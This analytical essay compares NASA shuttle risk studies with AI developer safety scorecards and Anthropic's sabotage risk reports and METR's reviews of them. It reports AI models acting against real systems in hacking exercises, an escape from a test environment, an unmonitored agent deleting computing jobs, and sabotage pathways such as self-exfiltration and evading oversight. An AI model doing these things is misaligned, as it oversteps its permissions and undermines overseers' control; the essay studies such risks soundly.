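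NASA also thought the estimate was too high, because a number of flights had not lost a tile, and it asked a contractor to redo the analysis. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of tiles with weak bonds. Only one tile had come off in the first 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more came off, the estimate rose back to about 1 in 1,000.

One loss in 68 flights is too little data to estimate a rate reliably, since the usual 95 per cent interval runs from one loss in 12 flights to one in 2,700. Paté-Cornell argues that weak bonds were the better signal, because technicians could find them before any tile came off.

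By 2000 NASA was building its own risk model of the whole shuttle, but had not carried over everything from the tile study. Paté-Cornell and Dillon found that the model left out errors in assembly and maintenance, and that NASA apparently assumed astronauts made no mistakes, except perhaps at landing. Teams at Johnson and Marshall worked under different ground rules, so their results were not directly comparable. NASA also lost the 1990 report, and asked Paté-Cornell for a copy on 2 February 2003, the day after *Columbia* broke up.

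### Columbia and the edge of the model

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) sets out the physical cause of the accident, which killed all seven astronauts. A piece of foam came off the external tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the front edge of the left wing, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels rather than tiles. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside.

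Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had identified foam from the tank as a hazard and recommended reinforcing it. They had also found time pressure and divided responsibility at NASA. But they had not studied the carbon-carbon panels, as Paté-Cornell pointed out. She said that their report was a risk analysis and not a prediction, though it was easy to read as a forecast in the first weeks after the accident, while the tiles were still the suspected cause.

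Leaving out the panels affected some of their advice more than the rest. The recommendation to keep the foam on the tank was still sound, because it would have protected the panels as well as the tiles. The map of critical tiles didn't help with the panels, because it ranked only tiles. When a model is incomplete, its advice about the source of a hazard is likely to be more reliable than its ranking of parts.

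The accident doesn't test the 1 in 1,000 figure either, because that figure was only for tiles. At that rate, the chance of losing a shuttle because of its tiles over the programme's 135 flights was about 13 per cent, so it isn't surprising that this never happened.

Estimates for the whole shuttle are easier to check. Before *Challenger*, people at NASA casually quoted failure chances as low as 1 in 100,000 per flight. A 1989 study for the launch of the Galileo space probe gave a median estimate of 1 in 78. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is roughly 300,000 times as probable if the chance of failure was 1 in 78 as if it was 1 in 100,000. The 1989 study had some advantage in this comparison because its analysts already knew about *Challenger*.

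### What the accident board found in the organisation

The board had far better access than most outside assessors have. Its investigators examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, and many employees spoke to them off the record. The board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

The shuttle programme's budget had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, while NASA kept planning launches as though the shuttle could fly on or near whatever date the agency set. The board found that staff relied on past success instead of testing, and that an informal chain of command had developed outside the rules. During *Columbia*'s last flight, the engineers assessing the foam strike had the right expertise but little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The board considered this the most compelling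 reason for the poor communication about the strike.

In its first briefings to the board, NASA described a philosophy under which any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board expected a vigorous safety organisation but found safety staff who often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. An assessor who had relied on the briefings would have rated NASA highly.

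Earlier reviewers had disagreed about the programme. In 1996 NASA was handing much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor, and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a committee that Congress had created, concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team found that the programme was using its past success to justify accepting more risk. The 1996 panel had judged the reorganisation before its effects were apparent, but some problems were already visible by then. In 1990 government auditors had reported that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and this was still true in 2003.

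### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The shuttle's design required the external tank to shed no debris. According to the board, debris did so much damage on *Columbia*'s first flight, in 1981, that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Fischbeck later estimated that over the first 50 launches, about 25 tiles per flight suffered damage of at least an inch. According to Spaceflight Now, managers came to accept some damage as normal.

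*Challenger* had followed the same pattern. Hot gas escaped past a rubber O-ring in a booster rocket joint, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. The joint had behaved unexpectedly on earlier flights. NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, neither tested it adequately nor fixed it, and their managers came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

In her study of the *Challenger* launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see a departure from what the design allows and judge it tolerable. When the next flight returns safely, they come to expect the departure and judge the next one by a looser standard. Vaughan found that the people involved had largely followed NASA's rules for accepting risk, so an investigator who looked only for broken rules would have missed the problem. The *Columbia* board compared its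 evidence with hers and found few differences between the two accidents.

Every organisation that runs complicated machinery has anomalies, most of them harmless, but an assessor can ask why the organisation relaxed a limit. A good reason is that a test explained the anomaly, not just that nothing went wrong on a run of flights.

Analysts can also use near misses to estimate the chance of a disaster before one happens. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a calculation, made after *Challenger*, that applied Bayes' rule to the shuttle's earlier near misses. It showed that NASA could have reached a much higher estimate of the chance of failure before the accident.

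### Stating a result when part of the model is missing

Suppose a harmful action by an AI system has to get past three checks before it does damage. An assessor knows that the first two each fail 10 per cent of the time but cannot see the third. Adding a third check can only lower the chance that every check fails, so the assessor can leave it out and still state an upper limit. If the first two fail independently, the limit is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If the assessor doesn't know how the failures of the first two are related, the limit is 10 per cent, because they might always fail together. The lower limit is zero in both cases, since the third check might never fail.

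Management can make checks fail together. Suppose one week in ten has a deadline, and in those weeks each of two checks fails 55 per cent of the time because tired staff skim the alerts. In other weeks each fails 5 per cent of the time, so each fails 10 per cent of the time overall. Even if the two checks fail independently within any given week, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or just over 3 per cent. An assessor who multiplied the two averages would get only 1 per cent.

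Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to techniques for making AI systems safe. Ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. One shared cause of failure that Dung and Mai list is organisational, since a developer may be unwilling or unable to make the sacrifices that safety requires.

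These upper limits apply only to harm that has to pass the checks, so the true risk may be higher if there is a way round them. Leaving out a safeguard can only make an estimate too high, while leaving out a hazard makes it too low. The tile study's 1 in 1,000 was therefore a minimum for the heat shield as a whole, if its inputs were right. The National Academies' *Risk Management Strategy* describes a 1995 estimate of 1 in 145 for a whole shuttle mission that likewise left out meteoroids and orbital debris. For the three checks, an assessor could report a risk of at most 10 per cent for actions that must pass all of them, and an unknown risk for any others.

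### Whether AI developers can have such numbers

Probabilistic analysis is most useful when a system has too short a history for ordinary statistics, because an analyst can break the system into parts for which data exist. AI developers have an advantage over NASA because they can plant thousands of harmful actions in front of a monitor and count how many it misses, whereas NASA could not launch thousands of shuttles. Paté-Cornell also describes a study of an airliner whose wing flaps sometimes dropped on one side in flight because of maintenance errors. The fault had never caused an accident, but her team calculated the chance that it would, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure.

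Incident reports can provide further data if staff feel safe filing them. Australian anaesthetists reported problems anonymously, and the first 1,000 reports included 80 cases of a disconnected breathing circuit. Paté-Cornell's team assumed that anaesthetists reported one case in ten, which gave a disconnection probability of about 7 in 10,000 per operation. If they had reported only one in twenty, the probability would double. A developer could make the same calculation for ignored alerts, and readers could see how much the result depended on the assumed reporting rate.

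There are also good reasons to doubt that this approach would work as well for AI developers. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had records from 33 flights of one basic design, and they could work out how heat affects aluminium. An AI developer may not keep one design long enough to build up such records, and a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the last term in the formula, and outsiders seldom learn enough about pay and deadlines to estimate the middle term.

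Pressure can distort numerical risk estimates as well. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, political pressure and a lack of hard data led to estimates of launch failure that differed more than a thousandfold. Before *Challenger*, NASA required analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data, and those experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis. AI developers that publish estimates of their own risks have a similar incentive to find low ones. Overestimating risk also does harm. During the Apollo programme, analysts used deliberately cautious figures and got such alarming results that NASA turned away from quantitative methods.

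These objections count most against a single probability of catastrophe for a whole company, and much less against a measured quantity such as the share of planted alerts that reach somebody who can stop a run. A ranking of remedies can be useful even when the absolute figures are doubtful, because an error that multiplies every figure by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. NASA disputed the tile study's estimate of 1 in 1,000, but inspectors at Kennedy could still use the study's map to choose which tiles to check first.

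## Scoring developers from their published documents

AI developers seldom give outsiders records as detailed as those behind the tile study, so most assessors work from what the companies publish. These assessors usually assign grades instead of estimating the chance of a disaster. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whole companies, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, rates only the companies' safety frameworks.

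### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It publishes the Index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators range from results on safety benchmarks to the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy.

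The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent every company a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company from A to F in the domains they knew. The indicators had no fixed weights, so each expert decided what mattered most within a domain. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0, and then averaged the domains.

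Some indicators have little to do with how a company manages danger. In the information-sharing domain, a company can lose marks for not answering the Institute's own survey, or for not endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. It also acknowledges that, by focusing on documents, it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe.

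### Ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024 and based them on all of each company's public documents. The current version, which first appeared in December 2025, covers 12 companies and uses 65 criteria that SaferAI adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. SaferAI fixed the weight of every criterion within its dimension.

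The possible marks are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. A zero means the framework does not mention the subject, and 50 per cent means it covers the subject moderately well, with important gaps. One researcher marked the first three dimensions, another marked governance, and two more checked everything. They ignored all other documents, partly because large companies publish more of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the reasoning behind each of the 780 marks.

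SaferAI acknowledges that a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The criteria test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything.

### Results by company

The table gives the latest results from both exercises. A dash means that the exercise did not cover the company.

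| Company | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks | Index, governance | Framework rating, overall | Framework rating, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | – | – |
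| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | 16% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | – | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | – | – |
| G42 | – | – | – | 24% | 38% |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | – | – | – | 18% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | – | – | – | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | – | – | – | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | – | – | – | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | – | – | – | 8% | 7% |

No company did well in the Index, where the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+ (2.66). The Institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as both a C and a C+, which is a reason to prefer the numerical scores. The median framework rating was 18 per cent, and a company that matched the best mark any company received on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

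Since the Winter 2025 edition of the Index, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Some of xAI's fall may come from changes in the evidence and indicators rather than in xAI's conduct. xAI did not answer the survey this time, and the Institute had added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the current-harms domain, in which xAI got an F.

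### A culture score worked through

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published scores for five companies, based on the same governance criteria as SaferAI's ratings. Each company's culture score was the average of its scores on three of those criteria.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tone from the top | 50% | 25% |
| Strong risk culture | 50% | 10% |
| Strong speak-up culture | 90% | 1% |
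| Culture (average) | 63% | 12% |

Culture made up 10 per cent of the governance score, so this 51-point gap changed that score by about five points. That was about half of the difference between Anthropic's governance score (48 per cent) and OpenAI's (38 per cent). Governance made up a quarter of a framework's total score, so the gap changed the total by only 1.3 points.

OpenAI's 1 per cent is the only mark on the sheet that is not a value on SaferAI's scale, and it may be a typing error for 10 per cent. Changing it to 10 per cent would raise OpenAI's culture score to 15 per cent and its governance score by 0.3 points.

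Such small amounts can still decide a ranking. In SaferAI's later ratings, Anthropic again got 63 per cent for culture and OpenAI got 20 per cent. That difference accounted for 1.1 points in the overall scores, and Anthropic finished one point ahead.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* attributes Anthropic's 90 per cent for speak-up culture to its promises of anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contract terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI got 25 per cent because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy without promising protection from retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in the Index that have published a whistleblowing policy, but SaferAI did not count OpenAI's because it is a separate document. Neither mark is based on evidence of what happens to employees who speak up.

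### How missing information counts

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that reviewed the company's responses to dangerous capabilities. The next version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". SaferAI's score for whether Google DeepMind has a committee that advises management on risk fell from 90 per cent in July 2025 to 10 per cent in its later ratings. Only someone with private access could tell whether the councils lost their role or carried on as before.

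SaferAI scores a practice as zero if a company's published documents don't mention it, so it does not separate "None found" from "None" as the AI Agent Index does. SaferAI justifies this by saying that its criteria cover practices companies ought to document in public. A low score means that the company's framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. This is reasonable for rating what companies commit to, but it can mislead a reader who wants to know how they behave.

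The July 2025 sheet can show how much a score depends on the rule for treating missing disclosures. Suppose every zero on it means that the developer disclosed nothing about that criterion. An assessor could leave those criteria out and average the rest, or accept the other marks as given and let each undisclosed practice be anything from absent to perfect, which gives a range of scores.

| Company | Governance score as published | Silent criteria left out | Range of possible scores |
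|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 48% | 53% | 48–57% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 62% | 38–71% |
| xAI | 23% | 44% | 23–76% |
| Google DeepMind | 16% | 38% | 16–68% |
| Meta | 15% | 23% | 15–58% |

OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic when criteria that a company's documents don't address are left out. All five ranges in the last column overlap, so ranking the companies' actual practices requires an assumption about what they have not disclosed. Anthropic has the narrowest range because it had only two zeros.

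Leaving out criteria that a framework doesn't address would also let a company raise its average by deleting the framework's weakest passages. Scoring silence as zero gives companies a reason to publish. The range is the most accurate guide to what companies do, but it makes them hard to rank.

The Future of Life Institute let its reviewers decide how to score missing information, and they disagreed. Some found little to evaluate about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. Z.ai received an F, while Alibaba Cloud received a D−, even though reviewers cited a case in which it had retaliated against an employee who reported a sexual assault.

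Silence is also weaker evidence about some companies than about others. Chinese developers must file security assessments with regulators and may therefore publish fewer voluntary commitments. If careful and careless Chinese companies are about equally likely to publish no framework, a missing framework has a likelihood ratio near 1. The Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to help them allow for this, but did not tell them how much to allow.

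### High marks for good drafting

A framework can earn marks for tone from the top if its language expresses a strong commitment to managing risk. SaferAI gave xAI 50 per cent on this criterion, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". It also gave xAI 50 per cent for risk culture, partly for saying that it might survey its employees about future developments in AI. xAI's overall culture score of 58 per cent was the second highest of the 12 companies, after Anthropic's. The Index, by contrast, reports no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. SaferAI also points out that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, despite having committed to share its test results.

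G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third in the framework ratings, with 90 per cent each for its management risk committee and its use of external auditors. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework. The marks may be fair, but a framework that SaferAI helped to write is likely to fit SaferAI's own criteria well.

Companies outside the leading five scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that the leaders could learn from them. It also raises the possibility that companies with weaker models can promise more because they are under less pressure to keep their promises.

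How well a developer's promise predicts its conduct seems to depend on what it promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. An assessor should therefore trust a high score for promising to secure models less than the same score for promising to watermark content.

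### Where the two exercises overlap

Five companies appear in both exercises, and Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the exercises were not fully independent. For its safety-frameworks domain, the Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence SaferAI had collected, although the Institute's own reviewers set the grades. Both exercises also relied on the same kind of company document, so a misleading framework could have skewed a company's score in both.

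SaferAI and the Index ranked Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite orders. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because Meta described in more detail how its models might cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index also counts safety research and the reports that accompany new models, and Google DeepMind was well ahead in those areas. SaferAI's ranking is more useful for judging what a company has bound itself to do, and the Index's is more useful for judging its wider safety work.

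The exercises can also judge the same arrangement differently. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends safeguards to the company's leaders. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90 per cent for having such a committee and a separate score of 50 per cent for whether anyone can challenge management. The Future of Life Institute instead recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the group. Anyone who saw only the 90 per cent score would not learn that the leaders had this power.

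The two assessments are also harder to compare because they cover different versions of Anthropic's framework. SaferAI rated the May 2025 version, while the Index reviewers read one from April 2026, by which time Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally.

### The case for scoring

Scoring applies the same questions to every company, which separate case studies rarely do. It can also show that a commitment is feasible. If one developer promises regular outside audits, its competitors will find it harder to argue that no company could. SaferAI publishes the reasons for its scores, so a reader who thinks one is wrong can find the passage it is based on and substitute a different score.

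The marks are fairly repeatable. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and the version of Anthropic's that SaferAI rated from May 2025, so the July 2025 sheet and the later ratings probably cover the same two texts. Ten of the 40 governance marks for the two companies changed, nearly all by one step on the scale. The changes mostly cancelled out, so Anthropic's governance score went from 48 to 49 per cent and OpenAI's from 38 to 35. Differences of one point, such as Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI or Meta's over Google DeepMind, are too small to mean much. The difference between Anthropic's 34 per cent and Cohere's 8 per cent is far too large to come from this variation.

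Repeated scoring also reveals when developers weaken their commitments. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. SaferAI lowered several of xAI's marks as a result.

Scores plausibly press companies to disclose more, but the published support for this is thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites four works on how companies respond to public evaluation. None of them is about AI developers, and one is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian school pupils, presumably cited by mistake.

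The Institute's survey is better evidence. Google DeepMind used it to share its internal whistleblowing policy, which its framework does not mention. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Index criticised this delay in the same month as the escape from OpenAI's test environment. No other company revealed how its outside tests related to internal use, so reviewers could not compare the companies on this point. OpenAI still came top in risk assessment, but if admissions like this lowered a company's grade and silence did not, companies would learn to leave the question blank.

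## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

A company's staff can ask its engineers questions that graders working from published documents cannot, such as what happens when an alarm goes off at night. Anthropic's staff did so for an October 2025 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe through sabotage. A model commits sabotage when it uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic then published risk reports on the whole company in February and August 2026. In all three reports, Anthropic made a partial model of itself, and later events have tested some of the assumptions.

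### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk of such sabotage very low but not fully negligible. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that the work took about six months and that his team spent most of the last several months asking colleagues who would see it if the model did something strange, whom that person would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. They had to talk to hundreds of people.

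The team had planned to argue separately that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that staff would catch it if it tried, but none of these arguments was strong enough. Without monitoring, Bowman said, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". He was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign aims, but could not rule out rare lapses in particular contexts. No leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to show that it would catch an attempt.

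The authors instead listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or distorting a government's decisions. They defended a few dozen smaller claims, then took a couple of pages per pathway to explain how those claims made it unlikely, for a total of about 60 pages. They kept revising the list until they felt reasonably confident that ruling out the nine pathways would rule out sabotage in general. A pathway missing from the list would leave the same kind of gap as NASA's tile study, which had not covered the part that led to the loss of *Columbia*.

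Bowman thought they learned more from the exercise than from their earlier safety cases for imaginary models. They found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although the argument on two or three pathways depended on those permissions. He called the document a "risk report" because in other industries a "safety case" implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not have.

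Two groups reviewed the pilot: a separate team inside Anthropic, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had no financial relationship with the company. Both saw the passages that Anthropic (2025) removed from the public version and commented on whether removing them was appropriate. They disputed some details but accepted the conclusion. METR said that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

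### People and procedures as premises

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a bridge, most of the premises concern steel and loads. For an AI model inside a company, many of them concern the staff. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model could not secretly alter the code of a safety experiment. The argument might rest on four premises:

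1. Somebody reviews every change to that code.
2. The reviewer, or an automated monitor, notices a suspicious change.
3. Whoever notices it tells a person with the authority to act.
4. That person acts before anyone relies on the experiment.

All four premises are claims about the organisation. If reviewers start approving changes without reading them because a deadline is near, the argument fails even though the model has not changed. A developer therefore needs the kind of evidence for each premise that an engineer would want for a beam.

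Such arguments can also rest on an unstated assumption that attempts are independent. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic reasoned in the August 2026 report that a model would need so many attempts to cause a catastrophe that staff would catch at least one. In a hypothetical example, a monitor that catches 20 per cent of attempts would have an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). If the same weakness in the monitor affects all ten, that chance could be as low as 20 per cent. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's argument for a related reason: staff already see and tolerate some misbehaviour, so they might not recognise the dangerous kind.

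### The February case on automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February assessed the company's activities as a whole, including models it ran only internally. It had four parts, on sabotage, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The part on automated research dealt with the danger that AI takes over most of the work of research and development, so that technology, and AI above all, advances too fast for anyone to manage. Anthropic rated this risk "very low". Its argument went as follows:

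1. The danger arises when AI can do nearly everything that people do to advance research in key fields.
2. Anthropic understands AI research best, so that field can serve as an early proxy for the others.
3. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model, is not close to automating Anthropic's own research.
4. The company's other models are weaker, so the risk from all of them is very low.

Almost everything depended on the claim about Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was running out of tests that could support it. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, but only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it could match an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) had conceded two weeks earlier that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

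The main remaining evidence was a survey in which 16 technical staff judged whether Opus 4.6, given up to three months of improvements to the tools around it, would have a better than even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent.

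### METR's objections

METR began its official review of this part on 6 March 2026 and sent Anthropic two versions on 27 April. In the original, METR found the evidence inadequate to show that the risk was very low. Anthropic had given the reviewers material that the public could not see: an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research, the survey questions, and details of how it had followed up the answers. The reviewers also used material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from a public report and replies to more than two dozen questions.

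The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out each objection. Several concern the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who all put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as sixteen who put it at 1 per cent. The result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two states of opinion, and only one of them fits a "very low" risk.
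- Five of the 16 at first gave an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up the others in this way, so the corrections could only lower the apparent risk.
- The survey opened by telling staff that it was a main input to deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The key question stood under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".
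- METR's own experiments on developer productivity had made it doubt that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work.

METR regarded the follow-up, the wording and the small sample as minor problems. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It regarded the coarse answers and the respondents' doubtful judgement as significant problems.

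Two further objections did not depend on the quality of the survey. First, Anthropic had given no argument for using AI research as a proxy. METR thought the assumption was probably right, but wanted evidence that automation would not become dangerous earlier in some other field. Second, Anthropic had assumed that danger begins at full automation. Progress might speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction of research, while AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results.

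METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had found Opus 4.6 too weak to pose a serious risk, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic's private material helped, but METR said it still needed this outside evidence. Much of that evidence did not exist in February, so Anthropic had published a rating that its own argument could not yet support. METR's way of confirming the rating also works only for models used outside the company.

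### The corrections and the terms of the review

Anthropic had counted one of the 16 employees as answering no to the key question, though that person had never directly answered it. METR called this a significant problem in its original review. It also had a minor complaint that the survey question was about "modest" improvements to the tools, but the report left that word out, which made the result sound slightly stronger. METR dropped both complaints from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct them. Its other objections and its conclusion stayed the same.

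Those two expected corrections are Anthropic's only recorded response to the substance of the review. They would make the description of the survey accurate without making the survey better evidence. Anthropic had reserved the right to remove sensitive information from METR's text and to veto publication. It used neither power, and a veto would have been visible because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

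By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had a stronger model. A forum user called joanv noticed that staff had begun using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day the risk report came out, and that the report did not mention it. Anthropic may not have known that day how much more capable the model was. METR limited its agreement with the report to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so by late April its verdict no longer covered Anthropic's most capable model.

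### The August 2026 report

In April Anthropic published an interim update that rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". Misalignment, which the company had earlier called sabotage, roughly means that a model acts on aims its developer would object to. The 186-page August report, which covered the period up to 15 July, raised the rating to "low".

In the text that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic said that its arguments pointed to a very low risk, but that "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low", because it had become less certain, and it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had run one hacking exercise 122 times on several models, with their usual safeguards off and access to the internet. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models acted against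 real targets in ten of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published its risk report.

Anthropic claimed that its arguments pointed to a "very low" overall risk, but it rated the risk higher, which counts in its favour. Mowshowitz found a flaw in the "very low" claim. The overall risk includes the risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model, which Anthropic had rated "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He was inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

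Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog rud.is describes that rating as unchanged. The table in the February report said "very low", but Anthropic used both phrases for this risk in February, and Mowshowitz notes that there seems to be no strictly defined boundary between them.

The evidence about automated research had changed more than the label had. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and that the company thought its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also had a new test, which measured how often a model could find the cause of problems its staff had already solved. An internal system called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, and Anthropic put the level at which a model could replace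 its research staff at 85 per cent. The test is better evidence than the survey because it measures work, but the 85 per cent threshold is still the company's own judgement, as the 0.6 in February was.

Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR had accepted the February rating partly because months of public use had revealed nothing alarming, and nobody can make that check on a model that stays inside the company. Since April, Anthropic's policy had allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, to request an outside review of a risk report, but the trust had not requested one for the August report.

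### What Anthropic's staff did not know

Insiders have far more data than outsiders, but someone still has to examine it. Anthropic started a large search of its past cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI disclosed its July escape. The search covered 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' real systems. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether it could affirm that these were the only cases. In its own assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said that Claude's actions were misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises.

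Staff can also be wrong about whether a safeguard is switched on. Anthropic runs filters that block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on conversations with outside contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had unfiltered access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse.

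This gap undermined a published rating. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and listed the filters among its protections. By then the filters had been off for the contractors for about nine months. In August Anthropic said the February rating should have been "low". METR had not reviewed that part of the report, and a reviewer who relied on the company's description of its safeguards would probably have repeated the mistake.

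In another incident in the August report, an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. No monitor covered the agent, and staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against. As rud.is observes, these accounts are more useful than the ratings because they contain specific claims that could turn out to be false.

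Colleagues may also share an assumption that none of them tests. Much of the August argument depends on the claim that current models cannot secretly evade the company's oversight. If they could, the lack of evidence of serious misalignment would be much less reassuring, because a capable, misaligned model could also leave little evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would then fail. A second internal team can find errors of fact and reasoning, as the pilot's reviewers did, but it uses the same logs and much the same methods, so its agreement adds less than agreement from a reviewer with separate evidence, such as METR's own tests of Opus 4.6.

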